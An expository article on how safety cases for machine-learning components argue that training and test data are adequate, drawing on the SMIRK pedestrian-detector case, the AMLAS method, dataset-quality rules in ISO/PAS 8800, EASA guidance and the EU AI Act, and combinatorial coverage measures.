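# Dataset adequacy and transfer learning in safety arguments for machine learning

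## What does a safety argument need from a model's data?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Many industries that build dangerous machinery rely on safety cases, and some now have to write them for systems with a machine-learning (ML) component, which learned its behaviour from data. Much of the argument then depends on the datasets used to train and test the component. These datasets are adequate if they support the claims that engineers base on them. Adequacy is harder to judge with transfer learning, which reuses all or part of a model from one setting to build a model for another, because the engineers then depend on data that somebody else chose for a different purpose.

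The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines risk by how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and calls a system safe when its risk falls below the level that society tolerates. A safety case tries to show that a system is acceptably safe in this sense. It makes a claim, such as "the car brakes in time for pedestrians", and supports it with evidence, mostly test results. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, and the assumptions are what that reasoning takes for granted, such as a clean lens or daylight. If an assumption is false, even excellent test results do not establish the claim.

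### A pedestrian detector

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published a complete safety case for SMIRK, a camera-based pedestrian detector that triggers emergency braking, along with the system's software and data. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, and its developers insist that nobody should put it in a real vehicle.

A radar tracks objects ahead. When the car is less than four seconds from hitting one, software passes the latest camera image to a neural network, which draws a box around any pedestrian it finds. A second network checks whether the image resembles the training data and can block the detection if it does not. If the detection is not blocked, the car brakes at full force. The team identified two hazards, missing a pedestrian and "ghost braking" for something that is not a person, and set numerical targets for the detector. It had to find at least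 93 percent of pedestrians within 80 metres, keep false detections to 0.1 percent of images at that range, and miss no more than 7 percent of pedestrians within 50 metres.

A programmer can write the four-second rule as a line of code, and a reviewer can compare that line with the requirement. Nobody knows how to write such a line for "pedestrian". The 93 percent target is written down, but only the training examples show what a pedestrian looks like. According to the National Academies committee, the specification of a learned component is its set of training examples. That specification is always incomplete, because no one can collect every possible image. Safety therefore depends on a kind of smoothness, in which an input that lies between training examples gets a response between theirs. The committee adds that this is hard to achieve with some ML algorithms.

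### Why code coverage does not carry over

The usual evidence for aviation software depends on the written requirement. That evidence includes structural coverage, a record of which parts of a program the tests have exercised. A demanding version, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For the rule "brake if an object is ahead and impact is less than four seconds away", testers need one case where both conditions hold, one where only the first fails and one where only the second fails. If a line never runs during testing, testers know which part of the program to examine.

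Testers learn almost nothing about a neural network from full code coverage, because a single photograph runs through practically all of the code. That code is a generic series of multiplications and additions, much the same for a pedestrian detector as for a cat detector. The network's behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and SMIRK's detector has about 7.5 million of them.

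In *Assured Autonomy*, a slide deck from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Kuhn attributes 88 percent of the cost of life-critical aviation software to verification and 12 percent to writing the code. This software must meet a test criterion called modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which Kuhn notes testers cannot apply to neural networks. They can count how many neurons a test set activates, but it is unclear how closely that count relates to accuracy. Kuhn advises measuring the inputs directly and then checking that the system handles them.

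### The data and their names

Developers use training data to fit a model, validation data to tune it during development and test data to measure the finished model's performance. Borg and colleagues divided eight human figures from the simulator's catalogue among these uses. They used three adults for development, with about 80 percent of the images for training and the rest for validation. They used the validation images to set how confident the network must be before it reports a pedestrian. The developers then tested the model on two more adults, and a separate group of engineers who had not helped build it tested it on a businesswoman, a construction worker and a child.

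The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work. SMIRK's narrow ODD covers a single-lane rural road in clear daytime weather, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. An operational profile adds how often each condition or input occurs in real use. Two roads can fit the same ODD but have different profiles, for example if one passes a school and pedestrians are more common there.

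A dataset is complete if it contains every relevant condition and combination of conditions, and representative if those conditions appear in the proportions found in operation. Coverage is the measured share of those conditions, or combinations of them, that the dataset contains. Whether a dataset is representative depends on what it is meant to represent. Borg and colleagues modelled their SMIRK dataset on fatal accidents in Sweden, where adult men account for 39 percent of the population but 57 percent of deadly pedestrian accidents. Men make up 50 percent of the dataset because the team raised the share of women for fairness.

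Distribution shift is a difference between the data that developers trained or tested a model on and the data it receives in use. The rural detector would face a large shift in a city at night. A carmaker that wanted a city detector might use transfer learning, with the countryside as the source domain and the city as the target domain. It could also start from a pre-trained model, one that has already learned from broad data, often at another organisation. Fine-tuning means training such a model further on target data, here pictures of city streets. A runtime monitor flags inputs or behaviour during operation that fall outside what the safety case assumed. SMIRK's second network does this.

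### Four claims, four ways to fail

A safety case for a learned component makes a chain of claims about data:

1. Training: the training data suffice for the model to learn the behaviour.
2. Test: the test data suffice to measure that behaviour.
3. Operation: real use resembles the test.
4. Origin: if the developers started from a pre-trained model, nothing in its history undermines the other three claims.

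Any one of these needs can go unmet while the others are met. SMIRK's runtime monitor learned what counts as normal from images of three adults in ordinary clothes. When the independent engineers switched it on, false detections within 80 metres fell from 330 to 23, but missed pedestrians rose from 210 to 2,972, out of roughly 152,000. Most of the new misses were images of the construction worker. The system still met its targets. The training data were too limited for the monitor, but the test data were good enough to reveal the problem.

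A failed test claim is harder to notice. If the developers had split frames from the same video between the training and test data, near-identical images would appear in both, and the score would partly measure memorization. The score would then not support the safety argument, even if the detector were good and road conditions matched the test data. Borg and colleagues guarded against a version of this problem by putting all frames from each video sequence in either the training set or the validation set.

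The size of a test set can also be misleading. The developers' test contained 135,139 images of pedestrians, and the detector missed 191 of them, or 0.14 percent. But the images show only two figures in 1,232 scripted walks, about 110 frames per walk, so they amount to far fewer independent trials than the total suggests. None shows a child. When the independent engineers included a child, the detector missed 4,255 of 202,712 images, and 4,126 of those misses were of the child. Nearly all the misses were beyond 80 metres, outside the range the targets cover. Within that range, the system found 99.4 percent of the children, even with the monitor running. The training was sufficient at the distances that mattered, but the developers' test could not have shown this for children.

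The operation claim fails when operating conditions differ from test conditions. The National Academies committee lists three causes of distribution shift: training data that cover part of the ODD poorly, training data from a simulator, and a change in the mix of cases. Its example of a changed mix is a medical imaging system trained on patients at a university hospital and then used for veterans or rural patients.

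SMIRK's results show how much the mix of images alone can affect the miss rate. Of the developers' 191 misses, 169 were among the 778 images in which the pedestrian touched the edge of the frame, typically someone entering or leaving the camera's view. The detector missed more than one in five of those people and almost nobody else. On a road where people step into view close to the car more often, still within the ODD, such images might make up 10 percent of the total instead of 0.6 percent. If the same detector missed each kind of image at the same rate as before, its overall miss rate would rise from 0.14 percent to about 2.2 percent.

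Production cars also have trouble when conditions change. *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, a November 2026 announcement from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, reports that in preliminary tests of model year 2025 vehicles, braking systems struggled to avoid contact consistently at high speed and in low light. Good results in daylight would not have revealed the low-light problem. The regulator has proposed giving major carmakers until September 2031, two years longer than planned, to meet its stricter standard.

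The origin claim differs from the other three because its failure undermines one of them, and the developers' own data may not reveal this. Suppose a supplier pre-trained a model on the same photographs that a carmaker later chooses for its test. The carmaker's records accurately show that its engineers kept training and test images separate, but the test score is still inflated.

The supplier's model may also have picked up a shortcut. The National Academies committee describes a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background as critical evidence of a bear. A pedestrian detector could come to rely on pavements in the same way. Borg and colleagues avoided inheriting such a shortcut by training their detector from scratch. Developers who start from the largest pre-trained models cannot easily investigate whether they have inherited one. The committee judges that the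 scale of those models and their data has so far made it virtually impossible to trace behaviour to its source.

### Average accuracy against safety targets

The best image classifier that the National Academies committee cites, from a 2019 paper, labels 97.0 percent of images correctly on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition. The committee compares this with a common baseline for safety-critical systems, an error rate of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. It concludes that existing ML methods alone cannot close the gap.

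One of the two numbers measures wrong labels on a fixed set of photographs, and the other measures how often a system fails. A detector that handles ten images a second and gets 3 percent of them wrong would err about a thousand times an hour, but many of those errors would be harmless because the next image comes a tenth of a second later. SMIRK's targets allow for this by tolerating one miss in five consecutive images. Later images won't always correct a miss, though, because whatever hides a pedestrian in one image will often hide the same pedestrian in the next.

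A good detector also doesn't guarantee a safe car. SMIRK braked at the first possible moment in all 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians but still hit two, who had started only 15 and 20 metres away. The comparison with 10⁻⁹ is best read as a rough indication of the gap.

The committee's more useful point is that training normally minimises the average error over all the examples, so a model can reduce that error by doing slightly better on common cases and worse on rare ones. A performance target that is also an average will not reveal this. In the developers' test, SMIRK missed 0.28 percent of pedestrians within 50 metres, far inside its 7 percent allowance, but it missed a fifth of the people at the edge of the frame. Borg and colleagues found this weakness because they also reported results for separate slices of the data.

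Frueh (2025), in *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*, reports how two committee members explain the divide. Thomas Dietterich says the ML community focuses on average-case accuracy, while safety engineers worry about the worst case. George Pappas, who chaired the committee, says safety engineers restrict the domain until they get the performance they need, whereas ML researchers want a model that generalises across all environments. SMIRK's restriction to a single-lane road follows the safety engineers' approach. General-purpose pre-trained models come from the ML researchers' approach, but a carmaker that fine-tunes one still has to meet the safety engineers' standards.

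The committee proposes that engineers divide the operating conditions into scenarios, set an accuracy target for each according to the potential harm, and specify how much training data each scenario needs and how those data must vary. A separate team would set its own requirements for the test data. The rest of the system would have to compensate for the remaining errors, using radar, lidar or more cautious driving. Even then, a detector of unfamiliar inputs works only if its training data varied in the same ways as the unfamiliar inputs it will encounter, and the committee accepts that nobody can check this before deployment.

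## What makes a dataset adequate, and what do the rules require?

To argue that a dataset is adequate, engineers must first decide which faults would make it inadequate. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2021), in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, surveyed more than two decades of research and concluded that data for a safety-critical system should be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. AMLAS, a method from the University of York, sorts data requirements under these four headings, and the SMIRK team did the same when it followed AMLAS to build its safety case.

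### Four properties

A dataset is relevant if it matches the setting where the system will work. German road signs are the wrong data for a car that will drive on British roads. Data can also be irrelevant because of leakage, which occurs when training examples contain information that the system will not have in use. In a medical dataset, for example, patients who already have a diagnosis may have distinctive identification numbers. A model can learn to recognise the numbers instead of the disease, and will then be of little use for new patients.

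A dataset is incomplete if it lacks an important combination of conditions. For the system that took snow as evidence of a bear, the missing combination was bears without snow.

Balance concerns how many examples of each kind a dataset contains. If nearly all the volunteers in a study are between 20 and 40, the model has few examples of anyone else to learn from. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, cite a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure. Men made up 93.6 percent of the patients in its training data, although doctors would use it for both sexes.

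Accuracy covers measurements and labels. Some labels are hard to get right because the categories are vague. For example, a person walking astride a bicycle could be a pedestrian or a cyclist. How labellers settle disagreements also matters. Hawkins and colleagues describe a study in which three retinal specialists labelled eye scans. When the researchers replaced the specialists' majority vote with labels the same three had settled by adjudication, the model's errors fell by 30 percent.

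Balance can conflict with representativeness. A dataset with equal numbers of every road sign is balanced but unrepresentative, because some signs are more common than others on real roads. Engineers who want a car to recognise a rare sign need extra examples of it. To estimate how often the car will misread signs on an ordinary journey, they need signs in their real proportions, so one dataset can't easily serve both purposes.

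### Complete with respect to what?

A dataset can be complete for one set of inputs and nearly empty for another. Ashmore and colleagues distinguish four sets, which overlap:

- The input domain is everything the model can accept. One high-definition colour image consists of more than six million numbers, and most combinations of those numbers look like static.
- The operational domain is what the model may receive in its intended setting.
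- The failure domain is what it may receive when another part of the system breaks.
- The adversarial domain is what it may receive from an attacker.

A fly on the camera lens belongs to the operational domain and a cracked lens to the failure domain. The distinction matters because engineers can identify conditions like the fly by studying the environment, but to identify faults like the crack they have to go through the system's design and ask which faults could change the model's input. Some faults never reach the model, for instance because a camera that fails its self-test stops sending images. For the rest, engineers will often have to create artificial examples, since breaking equipment on purpose is expensive and sometimes dangerous.

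For the adversarial domain, engineers can try the attacks they know about, which leaves the ones they do not. The operational domain is the most important of the four for an ordinary safety case, and Ashmore and colleagues listed measuring completeness there as an unsolved problem. It was one of eleven:

| Property | Data problems listed as open in 2021 |
|---|---|
| Relevant | Detecting backdoors, which are malicious examples that make a model misbehave on chosen inputs; showing that synthetic data suit the real setting; detecting and correcting leakage |
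| Complete | Measuring completeness for the operational domain; measuring it for the adversarial domain; obtaining examples from the failure domain |
| Balanced | Finding small, isolated groups of examples within a class; understanding how uneven features affect a model; correcting for them |
| Accurate | Keeping several human collectors and labellers consistent; verifying a complex simulation |

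Researchers have made progress on some of these. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the chipmaker Qualcomm, describes software that finds leakage by searching for near-identical images in training and test data. Other researchers split two driving datasets again so that the training and test sets no longer shared locations, and the measured performance of mapping models dropped significantly. These methods find shared images or places, but they would not find the telltale patient number.

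Labelling has also become faster. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, tools that outline objects automatically have cut manual work by about a third and are nearly as accurate as people. Someone must still decide how to label the outlined objects, such as a person on a bicycle.

Abbaspour and colleagues still list completeness among the main difficulties in checking a large dataset, because the space of possible inputs is so complicated. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) consider a more basic question unanswered, namely how to justify the four properties from a safety perspective. Researchers agree that data should be balanced, for example, but nobody has a general way to work out how much imbalance a given safety target can tolerate.

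### How AMLAS builds an argument about data

Data management is the third of the six stages of AMLAS. By then, the engineers have turned the safety requirements for the whole system into requirements for the model. Suppose a car 50 metres from a crossing has to identify pedestrians "in their correct position". That phrase doesn't define a correct output for a neural network that draws boxes on images, so the engineers might require that no box be more than 10 percent larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that would contain the whole person.

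The data stage begins with data requirements, which say what the examples must be like for a model to meet such targets. Paterson and colleagues give an illustration for a British road-sign detector:

- Relevance: the images resemble those from the car's own camera, and every sign is one found on UK roads.
- Accuracy: each labelled box contains the entire stop sign, even if something hides part of it.
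- Balance: the dataset has an equal number of examples of each sign in the Highway Code.
- Completeness: the dataset represents every viable combination of the listed conditions.

The conditions in that last requirement are rain, fog and glare, with four levels each, and ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign, with three levels each. Together they give up to 1,728 combinations for every sign.

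Next, the engineers must write a report explaining why data that met these data requirements would be good enough to train a model that meets its safety requirements. AMLAS suggests expert review and statistical analysis for this step but gives no formula.

The engineers then produce three datasets and keep a log of their decisions, such as why they reused old images or added simulated ones. The developers get the internal test data and the development data, which include what this report calls training and validation data. A separate team gets the verification data and tries to make the finished model fail in realistic ways. The developers must not see the verification data, because they could then fix the model's response to particular images without fixing the general weakness that the images reveal.

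The engineers then check the datasets against the requirements and explain any discrepancies. In the road-sign illustration, the images came from Germany, so the engineers had to remove signs that Britain does not use. They also discarded some speed-limit signs, because there were too many, and added synthetic images of heavy rain, because there were too few. Hawkins and colleagues describe a larger check covering 16,856 combinations of 43 signs, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of obstruction. If it showed that the dataset had no half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain in the early morning, for example, the engineers would have to fill that gap or explain why it does not endanger anyone.

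Finally, the engineers assemble an argument from a standard pattern. Its top claim is that the data are sufficient, and it rests on two narrower claims:

1. The data requirements are good enough. The justification report is the evidence.
2. The data meet those requirements. The evidence is the results of the checks, with a separate claim for each of the four properties.

The pattern makes it easy to see what supports what, but it does not stop engineers from meeting a requirement in an unhelpful way. The German dataset had too few examples of certain wildlife warnings, so the engineers in the illustration merged them into a single class. This balanced the classes, but a model trained on them cannot tell those warnings apart. That is harmless if the car should respond to all of them in the same way, but meeting the balance requirement does not show that it should.

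The treatment of verification data is also awkward. The argument pattern requires all three datasets to meet the data requirements, including balance and completeness. Yet Paterson and colleagues write that verification data need not be balanced or complete, and should contain a disproportionate number of difficult cases. Difficult cases help a team find failures, but a test set full of fog and half-hidden signs does not show how often the model will fail on an ordinary road. A safety case that claims a failure rate therefore needs other data as well.

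### SMIRK's requirements and its evidence

Borg and colleagues wrote 20 data requirements for SMIRK, adapting many of them from an earlier study of pedestrian detection. They removed the word "sufficient" from the earlier completeness requirements to make those requirements more specific. SMIRK's dataset had to include pedestrians at every distance from 10 to 100 metres, at every angle at which the camera could see an upright person, and at speeds from standing still to running at 15 km/h. A table links each data requirement to the safety requirements it supports, so a reviewer can see why it is there.

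The justification came from a formal inspection. Reviewers from the partner organisations read the data specification individually, each from an assigned perspective, then met to compare their findings. The authors made corrections, and the reviewers who had raised each problem checked that it was resolved. A similar inspection of the system requirements led to two more, which required the detector to find pedestrians of any size and of any appearance.

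SMIRK's narrow operational design domain let the team generate the data systematically. The sun is always overhead, the headlights are off and the sensors are clean. A pedestrian stands still or moves in a straight line at constant speed. The team combined four speeds, seven crossing angles, ten distances and two directions, and added walks along the road. This gave 616 scripted walks for each of the eight human figures, or 4,928 in total, plus 100 runs in which a simple shape such as a cone or a sphere crossed the road. The car stood still in all of these runs, although SMIRK is meant to work at up to 70 km/h. The car did move in the later tests of the whole system.

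To check relevance, the team reviewed the code that generated the images. Automatic tests confirmed that the images had the right dimensions and that the labelled boxes lay inside them. The team also plotted the pedestrians' distances, their positions in the image and the range of colours. The very different colours of a night-time picture added by mistake would have stood out.

For accuracy, the team relied mainly on the simulator, which can identify the pedestrian's pixels. Even these labels could be misleading. In one image, the labelled box was much larger than the visible part of the person, apparently because of a single stray pixel below a visible arm. The detector drew a smaller box, and the test counted it as an error.

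The requirements are specific enough for an outsider to check the data against them, and doing so reveals problems. One requirement calls for images of every type of pedestrian in the operational design domain, including children. The dataset as a whole meets it, since one of the eight figures is a child. But all the images of that child are in the verification data, and the three figures used to train the detector are adults. The team also compared proportions from the whole dataset, not the training data alone, with Swedish accident statistics.

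The team had good reason to do this, because the simulated scenes vary so little that putting the same figure in both training and test data would have made the test too easy. But there were only eight figures, and the detector cannot learn from those reserved for testing. Making the two datasets more independent therefore made the training data less complete, and the team could have avoided this trade-off only by adding more figures. The simulator's catalogue offered few, and all its children are boys and all its road workers are men.

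Another requirement is that the data include examples showing the effects of system failures. The log of how the team generated the data covers walking figures, simple shapes and empty roads, but no images from a faulty camera.

The examples without pedestrians are also few and lack variety. They make up just under 2 percent of the development images, and nearly all of them show an empty road, while the rest show a cylinder. A camera on a real road would record bins, signposts, trees and other objects without anyone planning it, but in the simulator objects appear only if someone adds them. Borg and colleagues say it remains an open question how to write data requirements for such negative examples when the data come from a simulator. They expect SMIRK's requirements to carry over to a real vehicle, but they name data management as one of the two AMLAS stages that would change most.

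### How much the argument proves

In the AMLAS argument pattern, Hawkins and colleagues claim that the data requirements are sufficient to make it *possible* to create a model that meets its safety requirements. They accept that data alone cannot guarantee that a model will meet its safety requirements.

The most direct way to show that training data are good enough is to train a model on them and show that it passes its tests. But this conclusion depends on the tests, and the engineers chose the test data using much the same list of requirements as the training data. If nobody thought of people in wheelchairs, they would be missing from the requirements, the training data and the test data. Every check would pass, and the safety case would not show the omission. The best reason to have a verification team that tries to break the model is that it may notice what the others missed.

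*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023), a paper from the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Munich, describes a way to locate such weaknesses. It builds on earlier work that separates a safety argument from the reasons for confidence in it. Confidence in the argument can fail in three places, and SMIRK has an example of each.

An argument that a dataset is adequate may assume the wrong context. SMIRK's argument assumes at most one pedestrian and no other traffic, so it would not apply to a road with two pedestrians, however good the data were. The evidence may also be unsound. SMIRK's label checks, for example, are only as reliable as the simulator that produced the labels. Finally, the conclusion may not follow from the evidence. Even if a dataset meets every requirement under all four headings, someone still has to judge whether the data are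 sufficient. The Fraunhofer paper reports that industry has no consensus on which methods are enough to evaluate an ML function in a safety-critical setting.

Of the three inferences, the one for data is the weakest. The paper traces the difficulty to what it calls the semantic gap, the difference between what people want a system to do and what they manage to specify. The gap grows as the environment and the system become more complex, and as the system takes over decisions from people, who bring an understanding of the situation that nobody has written down. For example, a driver told to watch for pedestrians doesn't need a separate instruction about someone in a carnival costume, but a detector trained on three adults in ordinary clothes might need one. Data requirements are an attempt to write that understanding down, but they will always be incomplete.

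Some researchers try to measure the remaining doubt in a safety case by giving each claim a degree of confidence and combining these into a total. The Fraunhofer paper points out that the values given to each claim are uncertain and partly subjective. A total of 95 percent could therefore rest on a dozen reviewers' opinions while looking more precise than any one of them. The paper favours a mixture of measurements and reasoned argument that engineers keep revising after the system goes into use.

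Defenders of explicit requirements can reply that the alternative is worse, because a reviewer can't check a claim that a dataset is simply large and varied. If the developer writes that the dataset covers every type of pedestrian, a reviewer can check whether it includes children. SMIRK supports this defence. Its inspection added the requirement about size, and under that requirement the verification team later reported the detector's trouble with distant children. An outside reader can discover that camera faults are missing only because the team wrote that they should be included.

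The defence is convincing but limited. Written requirements make it much easier to find data missing from the dataset. They help less with finding requirements missing from the list, although a reviewer with different experience may spot some. They also help the public only if people can read them. Borg and colleagues published SMIRK's data and safety case because they could find no complete, open example for a driver-assistance system.

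### Ten thousand annotated images

Engineers like requirements that a computer can check, but these may not address whether a dataset is adequate. Abbaspour and colleagues give an example for a model that labels every part of a road scene. Its training and validation data must contain at least 10,000 images, all fully annotated.

A dataset of 11,000 images passes the test if all of them have annotations. It fails if only 9,500 do, and a dataset of only 9,000 images also fails. A check like this is useful because it catches batches of images that skipped annotation without anyone noticing.

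A minimum of 10,000 images is a poor test of whether the model has enough to learn from. A camera that takes ten images a second records that many in under 17 minutes, so one drive down a sunny street would pass a test that 9,999 images carefully chosen from every season and type of road would fail. Abbaspour and colleagues say that reviewers should make sure the number is statistically adequate for the operating conditions, but they do not show how they arrived at 10,000 or how a reviewer would confirm that it is adequate. They also do not show how they derived the 2,200 frames they require for a test set.

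Another of their requirements is that no annotated pedestrian in the dataset may be more than 70 percent hidden. The tests check that the software accepts 70.0 percent and rejects 70.1 percent. A dataset in which every pedestrian is in full view would pass. SMIRK's version requires examples with different levels of obstruction, which is harder to check exactly but better reflects the car's need to detect partly hidden pedestrians.

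The paper uses these requirements to demonstrate testing methods, and it also recommends techniques for working out what could go wrong with a dataset. In one, engineers apply words such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to each part of a dataset and ask what would follow. This can uncover gaps that counting images cannot, such as "no pedestrians at night". In another, experts use their experience to guess at likely errors, such as a model mistaking shadows for obstacles, and then add images to test for them.

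The publishers of well-known driving datasets show the same preference for what is easy to document. Abbaspour and colleagues examined the publishers' documentation for KITTI, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset. For all three, they found explicit evidence that the data were intact and traceable, and that others could verify results obtained with them. They found only partial evidence that the data were accurate, complete and representative, and no evidence that the training and test data in nuScenes and Waymo were independent. The gaps are understandable because researchers built these datasets to compare models, not to support safety cases, but an engineer who reuses one in a safety case would still have to fill them.

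### What the rules ask for

Official documents on ML data now exist for several industries, though they differ in legal force. ISO/PAS 8800, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It is a voluntary "publicly available specification", a type of document that standards bodies issue before a full standard is ready. Abbaspour and colleagues list nine dataset properties from it: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. Balance, one of the four properties in the 2021 survey, is not on the list, and representativeness and independence now appear under their own names. The specification also recommends a safety analysis of a dataset's requirements, design and implementation.

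In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published a concept paper with guidance on machine learning (ML). The agency expects applicants to write their own data quality requirements and show that their datasets meet them. In November 2025 it opened a consultation on NPA 2025-07, a proposal to turn such guidance into detailed specifications. Two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States, have been drafting a joint process standard for aircraft products that use ML, numbered ED-324 and ARP6983.

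Article 10 of the EU's AI Act sets out data requirements for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Developers must examine their data for bias and identify gaps that could prevent them from complying. The data must also reflect the geographical and practical setting where people will use the system, so data that are adequate for one hospital or country may not be adequate for another.

| | Completeness | Representativeness | Independent test data |
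|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Data cover the defined inputs, safety-critical scenarios and plausible disturbances | One of the nine properties | No leakage between datasets through shared sources or collection methods |
| EASA concept paper | Data cover the operational design domain as far as the applicant's own requirements specify | Key characteristics have a similar distribution to those in operation | Separate training, validation and test sets, with a level of independence that the applicant specifies |
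| AI Act, Article 10 | Data are as complete as possible for the intended purpose | Data are sufficiently representative, including of the people on whom the system will be used | Test data serve for an independent evaluation |

ISO/PAS 8800 is the most concrete about independence. As Abbaspour and colleagues explain it, developers violate this property if they put consecutive frames of one video into both training and test data, or collect all the data on the same streets in the same weather. SMIRK's separation of human figures avoids the first fault, but its data would probably have the second, because every image comes from the same simulated countryside.

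The AI Act is the most specific about people. EASA distinguishes most clearly between completeness and representativeness, a distinction that matters for rare dangers. A dataset could match the real frequency of fog and still contain only three foggy images. It would be representative, but no one could judge from it how the system behaves in fog.

Article 10 and EASA's concept paper set no minimum number of examples or required percentage of coverage, and the nine properties in ISO/PAS 8800 have no numbers attached either. The figure of 10,000 images is Qualcomm's illustration and has no basis in the specification. Leaving out numbers is reasonable, since a number that suited a pedestrian detector would be meaningless for a model that reads X-rays. But the requirements then depend largely on how people interpret words such as "sufficiently". Two developers could follow the same rule and collect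 very different amounts of data, and a regulator who thought one had too little would have to argue the case from the details.

Standards may narrow what counts as an adequate dataset. European standards bodies are drafting prEN 18284, on the quality and governance of datasets, to help developers comply with Article 10. For medical devices, the International Electrotechnical Commission issued a publicly available specification, IEC PAS 63621, in 2026.

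In the version the EU passed in 2024, Article 10 applies to medical devices that need an outside assessment, but not directly to cars, aircraft or trains. Lawmakers are supposed to take its requirements into account when they write future rules for those industries. That version set starting dates of August 2026 for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring, and August 2027 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, partly because the standards developers would need were not ready.

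## Can coverage of the operating conditions be measured?

To measure coverage, engineers first have to break the operational design domain (ODD) into factors, such as rain, light and distance to the pedestrian, and give each factor a set of values, because a computer cannot check a dataset against a phrase like "rural roads in clear daytime weather". Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, call the factors and their ranges the taxonomy of an ODD. The ontology describes how the factors affect one another, for instance how a car's speed limits how sharply it can turn. Engineers need both, because a dataset should not be penalised for lacking a combination that cannot occur.

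Every example in the dataset then needs a label for each factor, such as "night, rain, child, partly hidden". A program can use these labels to list which combinations appear and which are missing.

### Counting combinations

Combinatorial coverage is a counting method from software testing. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Cody, Lanus and colleagues, 2022) defines a dataset's *t*-way combinatorial coverage as the number of value combinations of *t* factors that appear in it, divided by the number of valid combinations. The combinations are pairs of values when *t* is 2 and triples when *t* is 3.

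Kuhn gives an example with four factors, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, each either 0 or 1. The test set has four rows, 0000, 0110, 1001 and 0111. Suppose a 1 means night for *a*, rain for *b*, a partly hidden pedestrian for *c* and a child for *d*. The first row is then an adult in full view on a dry day, and the last is a partly hidden child on a rainy day. The four factors form six pairs, and each pair has four possible combinations of values, which makes 24 in total.

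| Factors | Combinations in the test set | Missing | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, *b* (night, rain) | 00, 01, 10 | 11 | 0.75 |
| *a*, *c* (night, hidden) | 00, 01, 10 | 11 | 0.75 |
| *a*, *d* (night, child) | 00, 01, 11 | 10 | 0.75 |
| *b*, *c* (rain, hidden) | 00, 11 | 01, 10 | 0.50 |
| *b*, *d* (rain, child) | 00, 01, 10, 11 | none | 1.00 |
| *c*, *d* (hidden, child) | 00, 01, 10, 11 | none | 1.00 |

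The four rows cover 19 of the 24 pairs, or 0.79. The five missing pairs are rain at night, a hidden pedestrian at night, an adult at night, a hidden pedestrian in dry weather and a pedestrian in full view in the rain. Adding two images, one of an adult in full view on a rainy night (1100) and one of a partly hidden adult on a dry night (1010), would cover all five.

The same four rows cover only 15 of the 32 possible triples, or 0.47, and 4 of the 16 full combinations, or 0.25. A coverage figure therefore means little without the value of *t*.

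The number of possible combinations grows quickly as more features are considered together. Kuhn also describes a collection of satellite images by twelve features, each divided into three bins. This gives 594 pairs of feature values, 5,940 triples and 531,441 full combinations. Each image contains 66 of the pairs and 220 of the triples, but only one full combination. A modest dataset can therefore cover every pair, but covering every full combination would take more than half a million images.

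Engineers have some reason to stop at small values of *t*. Cody and colleagues report that interactions among a few components cause nearly all failures in conventional software. It is less clear that learned components fail in the same way. Kuhn quotes one accident account in which a camera failed to recognise a white truck against a bright sky, a combination of two factors. In another, sensors missed street signs and pedestrians because of the car's angle, the rain and the direction of the sun. A test set that covered every pair of factors could still have lacked this combination of at least three.

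Cody and colleagues tested whether missing pairs affect a learned model's accuracy. They trained a network on upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether it contains a closed loop, how dense the ink is, and where the image falls on a map of similar images produced by another network. Among digits rotated by 45 degrees, the network classified 49 percent correctly when the training data contained all of the image's pairs, and 18 percent when at least one pair was missing. The usefulness of the measure depended on the choice of factors. When the team left out the map position, coverage no longer correlated with error, because rotating a digit barely changes its loops or its ink.

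### A factor nobody listed

A coverage measure, like a written data requirement, cannot reveal a condition that nobody listed. In a rail example from *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, Sahu and Carlan (2024) trained a model to mark the track in images taken from trains and trams. Using labels for weather and surroundings, they found that the data covered 712 of 714 pairs of conditions, or 99.7 percent.

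The weather labels included sunny, rainy and cloudy, but not foggy. When Sahu and Carlan added artificial fog to the test images, the overlap between the areas the model marked and the correct ones fell from 57.68 to 43.87 percent. If fog had been on the list, coverage would have been lower and the gap would have been obvious. They found a similar gap in a dataset of German road signs, where snow was missing from the labels. When they added artificial snow, a stop-sign detector's miss rate rose from 3.33 to 32.6 percent.

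### Two million rows from a flight simulator

Combinatorial coverage gives common and rare combinations of conditions the same weight, so it measures completeness but not representativeness, and the two can differ greatly. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, German Aerospace Center, August 2026) presents a procedure that checks both. The paper applies it to two neural-network systems that help aircraft avoid each other, one by climbing or descending and the other by turning. The data consisted of 1.97 million rows from simulated encounters that the team had originally run for other purposes.

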